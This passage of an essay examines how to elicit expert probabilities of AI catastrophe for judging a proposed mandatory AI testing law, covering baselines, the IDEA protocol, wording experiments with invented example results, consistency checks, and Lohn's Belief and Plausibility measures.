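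The versions also differ in how much they discount future benefits. OMB's 2003 version used a default rate of 7% a year, with lower rates allowed in some cases, and the 2023 draft proposed 1.7%. A dollar of damage fifty years away counts for about 3 cents today at 7% and 43 cents at 1.7%. AI experts have no special knowledge of which geographic scope or discount rate to use, so they should estimate the worldwide, undiscounted risk and leave those choices to whoever uses the estimate. Similarly, Cordes recommends showing the unweighted result first when benefits are weighted by income, so that readers can see what the weights changed.

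Climate researchers have even more baselines to choose from. *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026) uses five standard accounts of how the world's population and economy might develop. Without a climate target, the extra energy the atmosphere traps by 2100 ranges from about 5 to 8.5 watts per square metre across these accounts. Policies that held it to 4.5 watts would prevent 0.5 watts under the lowest baseline and 4 watts, eight times as much, under the highest.

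An extreme baseline makes a policy look more powerful. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) concludes that medium-to-high emissions scenarios are better baselines for judging mitigation than the highest-emissions scenario. It also notes that the baseline changes as governments adopt new policies, which is a good reason to put a date on any baseline for AI.

Treating today's conditions as the baseline causes a different error. *IMPACT* (2022), which models emissions from cities, projects that a warmer climate will raise buildings' energy demand by 10% by 2050. It concludes that ignoring this rise makes an efficiency policy look more effective than it is. Suppose a policy saves a fifth of the energy buildings would otherwise use. Analysts who ignored the rise would expect demand to fall 20% below today's level, but it would fall only 12%. Even so, the policy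 would save more energy than they expected, because it would save a fifth of a larger total. Similarly, if AI is becoming more dangerous, the risk could be higher after a testing law than before it, even though the law prevents many disasters.

Percentages can be less sensitive to the baseline. *Environmental impact assessment for climate change policy* (2017) reports that in a model of the economy and climate, the exact baseline usually has little influence on results expressed as a percentage difference from it, as long as it is reasonable. The baseline matters more when a policy has an absolute target, because it determines how much effort the target requires. This is encouraging for estimates of relative risk reduction, but experts may not reason as consistently as a model, which applies the same equations to every baseline.

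### What a structured protocol adds

A structured protocol lets organisers check how experts have read the scenarios. One such protocol is IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, explain it to doctors planning trials for rare diseases, another field with little data.

Ten to twenty experts receive a dossier of evidence and answer the questions privately. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then see everyone's answers without names, discuss why the answers differ, and privately answer again. An analyst combines the final answers.

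Two specialists from outside the panel check the questions for clarity beforehand, and the discussion can expose misunderstandings they missed. For example, an expert might discover that half the panel had ignored testing done before internal use. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the discussion is meant to give panelists a shared understanding of terms but not a consensus on the answers.

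*The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) as a method in which experts discuss their private judgements until they reach a consensus. This gives a policymaker one agreed answer, but IDEA is better for testing wording because experts give separate final answers, which show how much they still disagree after they have understood the question.

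Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) write in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that elicitation protocols have spread slowly in natural resource management, despite evidence that structured methods improve judgements. They blame a shortage of practical examples. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that where data are scarce, nobody can tell which protocol gives the most accurate answers, and this applies at least as much to AI catastrophes.

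Jiang and colleagues recommend asking experts separately for the outcome with a treatment and the outcome without it, because doctors are more familiar with patients' outcomes than with abstract measures of effect. They warn that experts will probably anchor one answer on the other, so analysts should not treat the two as independent. For a new and unfamiliar treatment, they suggest asking only about patients who do not receive it.

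Applied strictly, this last rule would prevent anyone from valuing the testing law, since nobody has experience of it. A reasonable compromise is to ask experts about the parts that resemble something they have seen. The primer has sample questions for doctors about 20 of their patients. Organisers could similarly ask people who test AI models how many of 20 models with a dangerous ability they would catch in the time allowed.

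Suppose experts think that 75% of the risk comes from models the law covers, that testers would catch the problem in half of those cases, and that the company or agency would then prevent the harm 80% of the time. The relative risk reduction is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 30%. This calculation leaves out some effects, such as companies taking more care because they expect a test, or less care because they have passed one. But it shows which estimates experts disagree on, and researchers can check the detection estimate by planting flaws in models and counting how many the testers find.

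Such exercises could also help with Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Jiang and colleagues think these questions are hard to find for rare diseases. Researchers could create them for AI testing, although skill at predicting what testers find may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

### A test with four versions

Even careful organisers cannot foresee which parts of a description will change the answers, so they should randomly assign experts different versions. To see the effect of content, they could pair each of two baseline descriptions with each of two descriptions of the law. The brief baseline specifies only that Congress passes no testing law. The detailed one adds that leading companies continue voluntary testing and existing foreign rules stay in force. The brief description of the law is "mandatory outside testing",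 and the detailed one is the specification above.

Each expert reads one combination and estimates the risk over the three years with and without the law. The invented results are:

| Baseline | Law | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Brief | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.50 points | 50% |
| Brief | Detailed | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.30 points | 30% |
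| Detailed | Brief | 0.6% | 0.36% | 0.24 points | 40% |
| Detailed | Detailed | 0.6% | 0.42% | 0.18 points | 30% |

The absolute reduction in the last row is 36% of that in the first, but we couldn't see why from those two versions alone. Testing all four shows that the detailed baseline lowers the starting risk from 1.0% to 0.6%, and the full change lowers the relative reduction from 50% to 30%. Each multiplies the absolute reduction by 0.6, so they contribute equally to the fall to 36%.

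The relative reduction is 30% in both rows with the detailed law. This may be because the detailed law includes powers that no voluntary scheme has, such as blocking a release, so experts give it the same proportional effect whichever baseline they read. With the brief law, they may assume that mandatory testing would largely repeat the voluntary testing in the detailed baseline, which would explain why the relative reduction falls from 50% to 40%. But the matching percentages for the detailed law do not settle its value, because the absolute reduction is 0.30 points in one row and 0.18 in the other.

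The detailed versions add facts, so these gaps could all be specification differences. The four absolute reductions average about 0.31 points, but that average is not the value of any particular law against any particular baseline. A legislator considering the specified law should use the last row if its facts are right. If companies are about to abandon voluntary testing, the detailed baseline is wrong and the organisers need to write another.

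Details might also influence experts just because they are prominent. To check, organisers could put all the facts in a dossier that everyone reads, and repeat them in the question for only half the panel. Suppose experts then estimated the baseline risk at 0.7% with the short question and 0.6% with the long one. Unless some experts had skipped the dossier, both groups would have had the same information, so the gap of 0.1 percentage points would be a wording artifact caused by the repetition.

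### Separating wording from disagreement

To look for other artifacts, the organisers paraphrase the last row without changing its content. One version might describe the intervention scenario first, and another might ask for chances in 100,000 instead of percentages. Someone other than the writer should first check that all versions cover exactly the same courses of events.

Suppose four groups of 20 experts each read a different paraphrase, and their average relative reductions are 24%, 28%, 32% and 36%. It would be easy to conclude that wording moves the answer by 12 points. But experts within each group also disagree, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the group averages would differ somewhat even if wording had no effect. The organisers can subtract the variation they would expect by chance:

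wording variance = variance of the group averages − (variance within groups ÷ experts per group)

= 26.7 − (400 ÷ 20) = 6.7

The estimated effect of wording has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points (the square root of 6.7), far less than the 20-point disagreement among experts. The estimate is rough because it comes from only four paraphrases, and the data are compatible with wording having no effect.

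A small wording effect can still matter, because adding experts does not reduce it. If all 80 experts read the same paraphrase, the choice of experts would add 2.2 points of uncertainty to their average (20 ÷ √80), and the choice of paraphrase would add 2.6. Spreading the same experts over four paraphrases would halve the uncertainty from the choice of paraphrase to 1.3 points.

Few organisers will find 80 qualified experts. With a smaller panel, each expert could answer two paraphrases several weeks apart, so that stable differences between people cancel out. Some should get the same paraphrase twice, to show how much answers change when the wording stays the same. Experts may remember and repeat their first answer, which would hide an effect of wording, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter than in a comparison of separate groups.

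Organisers should measure the effect of wording in the first private round, before the experts talk. During the discussion, they can show the experts all the versions of the scenario and ask which phrases led to different answers. If the gap between versions disappears in the second round, the discussion probably cleared up a misunderstanding, or the experts moved towards the group.

### Checking and reporting the estimates

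Some answers cannot all be right, whatever the future holds. Organisers can check for these contradictions and ask the expert to resolve them:

- The risk for 2028 alone should not exceed the risk for 2028 to 2030.
- The risk of more than a million deaths should not exceed the risk of more than 100,000.
- Separate estimates for each way a catastrophe could happen should agree with the estimate for catastrophe as a whole, after allowing for overlap.
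- The relative reduction should match the one implied by the law's coverage, the testers' success and what happens after a bad result, unless the expert can name another effect that explains the difference.

An expert's overall forecast must equal the average of their conditional forecasts with and without the law, weighted by the chance that it passes. This familiar check does not apply to causal forecasts, which need not average to the overall forecast. In the earlier example of a legislature that acts mostly after shocks, the overall risk was 7.1%, but the weighted average of the two causal forecasts is 7.4%. An organiser who adjusted the forecasts to remove that gap would introduce an error.

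The final report should show each source of variation separately. For the invented panel, it could state that the law lowers the risk from 0.6% to 0.42% if voluntary testing continues. If the experts' answers follow a bell curve, the middle half put the relative reduction between about 17% and 43%. Averages for the four paraphrases ranged from 24% to 36%, and chance could explain much of that difference. Results for any other baseline should go on a separate line, because readers could not tell from a single wide range whether to consult more experts, rewrite the question or find out what companies plan to do.

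Whether the range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and the law would cost $1 billion over the three years. The law would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the estimates from all four versions in the table and all four paraphrases are above that. If the law cost $2 billion, it would need to lower the risk by more than 0.2 points. The estimates from the three versions with a brief description are above that threshold, but the estimate from the fully detailed version is below it. The paraphrases also fall on both sides, ranging from 0.14 to 0.22 points. In that case, the organisers should tell the legislator that the panel cannot settle whether the law is worth its cost.

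### What the procedure costs

Jiang and colleagues cite estimates that an elicitation takes two weeks to four months to prepare and another two to six weeks to carry out. That is feasible for a government considering a major law, but too slow for a company deciding whether to release a model next week. A smaller version, with one detailed scenario, two outside reviewers and two paraphrases, would still catch some of the worst problems.

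Long scenarios can also tire experts, who may skim them or rely on whatever they remember best. The team that ran the panel with slow and rapid scenarios gave this as a reason for keeping its descriptions short. A detailed question could therefore produce less reliable answers than a brief one. It helps to put background in the dossier and leave out any detail that would not change a reasonable expert's answer.

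Detail can also bias the answers, as the experiments on unpacking showed. The organisers should describe both scenarios in similar detail and ask an opponent and a supporter of the law to look for slanted passages. It is best to add reciprocal scoring after the text has passed these checks, since it can reward experts for misreading the text in the same way.

### Should such probabilities guide policy?

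Good wording makes experts answer the same question, but they may still not know the answer. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, and engineers can estimate the risk of a bridge failing from well-tested theory. Nobody has such records or theory for AI catastrophes. A panel could pass every check above and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the careful procedure might give its guesses more authority than they deserve.

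Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, responds to a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Cotra is much more worried about AI than the newsletter's writers are, but has some sympathy for their position. Courts exclude even informative rumours, and science has similarly strict rules because people have biases and conflicts of interest. Cotra suspects that relaxing those rules for policymaking would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation.

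The drawback of strict rules is delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus, by Cotra's estimate. AI is changing so fast that a similar delay could be deadly. Cotra hopes that research on AI models can produce enough agreement to support technical standards in time.

For the testing law, the objection applies more strongly to the 0.6% baseline risk than to the 30% relative reduction. The baseline rests almost entirely on judgement, while the reduction depends partly on how often testers find dangerous flaws, which researchers can measure. A legislator who distrusts the 0.6% can ask how high the baseline risk would have to be for the law to be worth its cost. If the law cost $1 billion, the answer would be about 0.33%, because 30% of that is 0.1 points. Deciding whether the risk is above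 that level is still hard, but easier than choosing an exact figure. If the legislator has no view on that either, the objection succeeds, and they have to decide on other grounds, such as how easily Congress could repeal the law.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to show how little experts know. Suppose you have seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of only one star, so your *Belief* in rolling a star, the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the *Plausibility* of rolling a star, what remains after removing the evidence against it, is 4/6. Judging from the three sides you have seen, you might give a probability of 1/3.

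Lohn divides an expert's opinion about an AI catastrophe into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C ÷ (C + N). An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 gives a probability of 25%, and so does an expert who knows almost nothing, with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell which of these experts gave it.

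Lohn would still ask experts for probabilities, but would also ask, separately, how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it will not. The answers could clarify some disputes. Lohn shows that sceptics and worried experts whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could, mathematically, have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they do not know.

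These measures are harder to apply to the difference between two futures. Suppose an expert is 80% ignorant in both scenarios, and the law lowers C from 0.002 to 0.001 while N rises from 0.198 to 0.199. The probability halves, from 1.0% to 0.5%, and so does Belief, from 0.2% to 0.1%, but Plausibility only falls from 80.2% to 80.1%. An opponent could cite Plausibility to argue that the law makes almost no difference, while a supporter could cite the probability or Belief to argue that it halves the risk.

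Lohn offers "How certain are you that this risk will occur?" and "How strong is the evidence supporting this hypothetical outcome?" as alternatives, but the two could easily get different answers, because an expert might feel quite certain while admitting that the evidence is weak. Organisers would have to randomise these questions as well.

Combining experts' estimates requires further choices that can change the result. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about everything else, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming, but argues that the method's main purpose is to help people think and communicate more clearly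 about risk, and that accuracy is secondary.

The extra questions are probably most useful when they concern the measure itself. A panel could rate the strength of the evidence that outside testing would remove at least a fifth of the risk, and separately rate the evidence that it would not. If both are weak, another round of forecasts will add little, and the organisers would do better to spend their money measuring how many planted flaws the testers catch.
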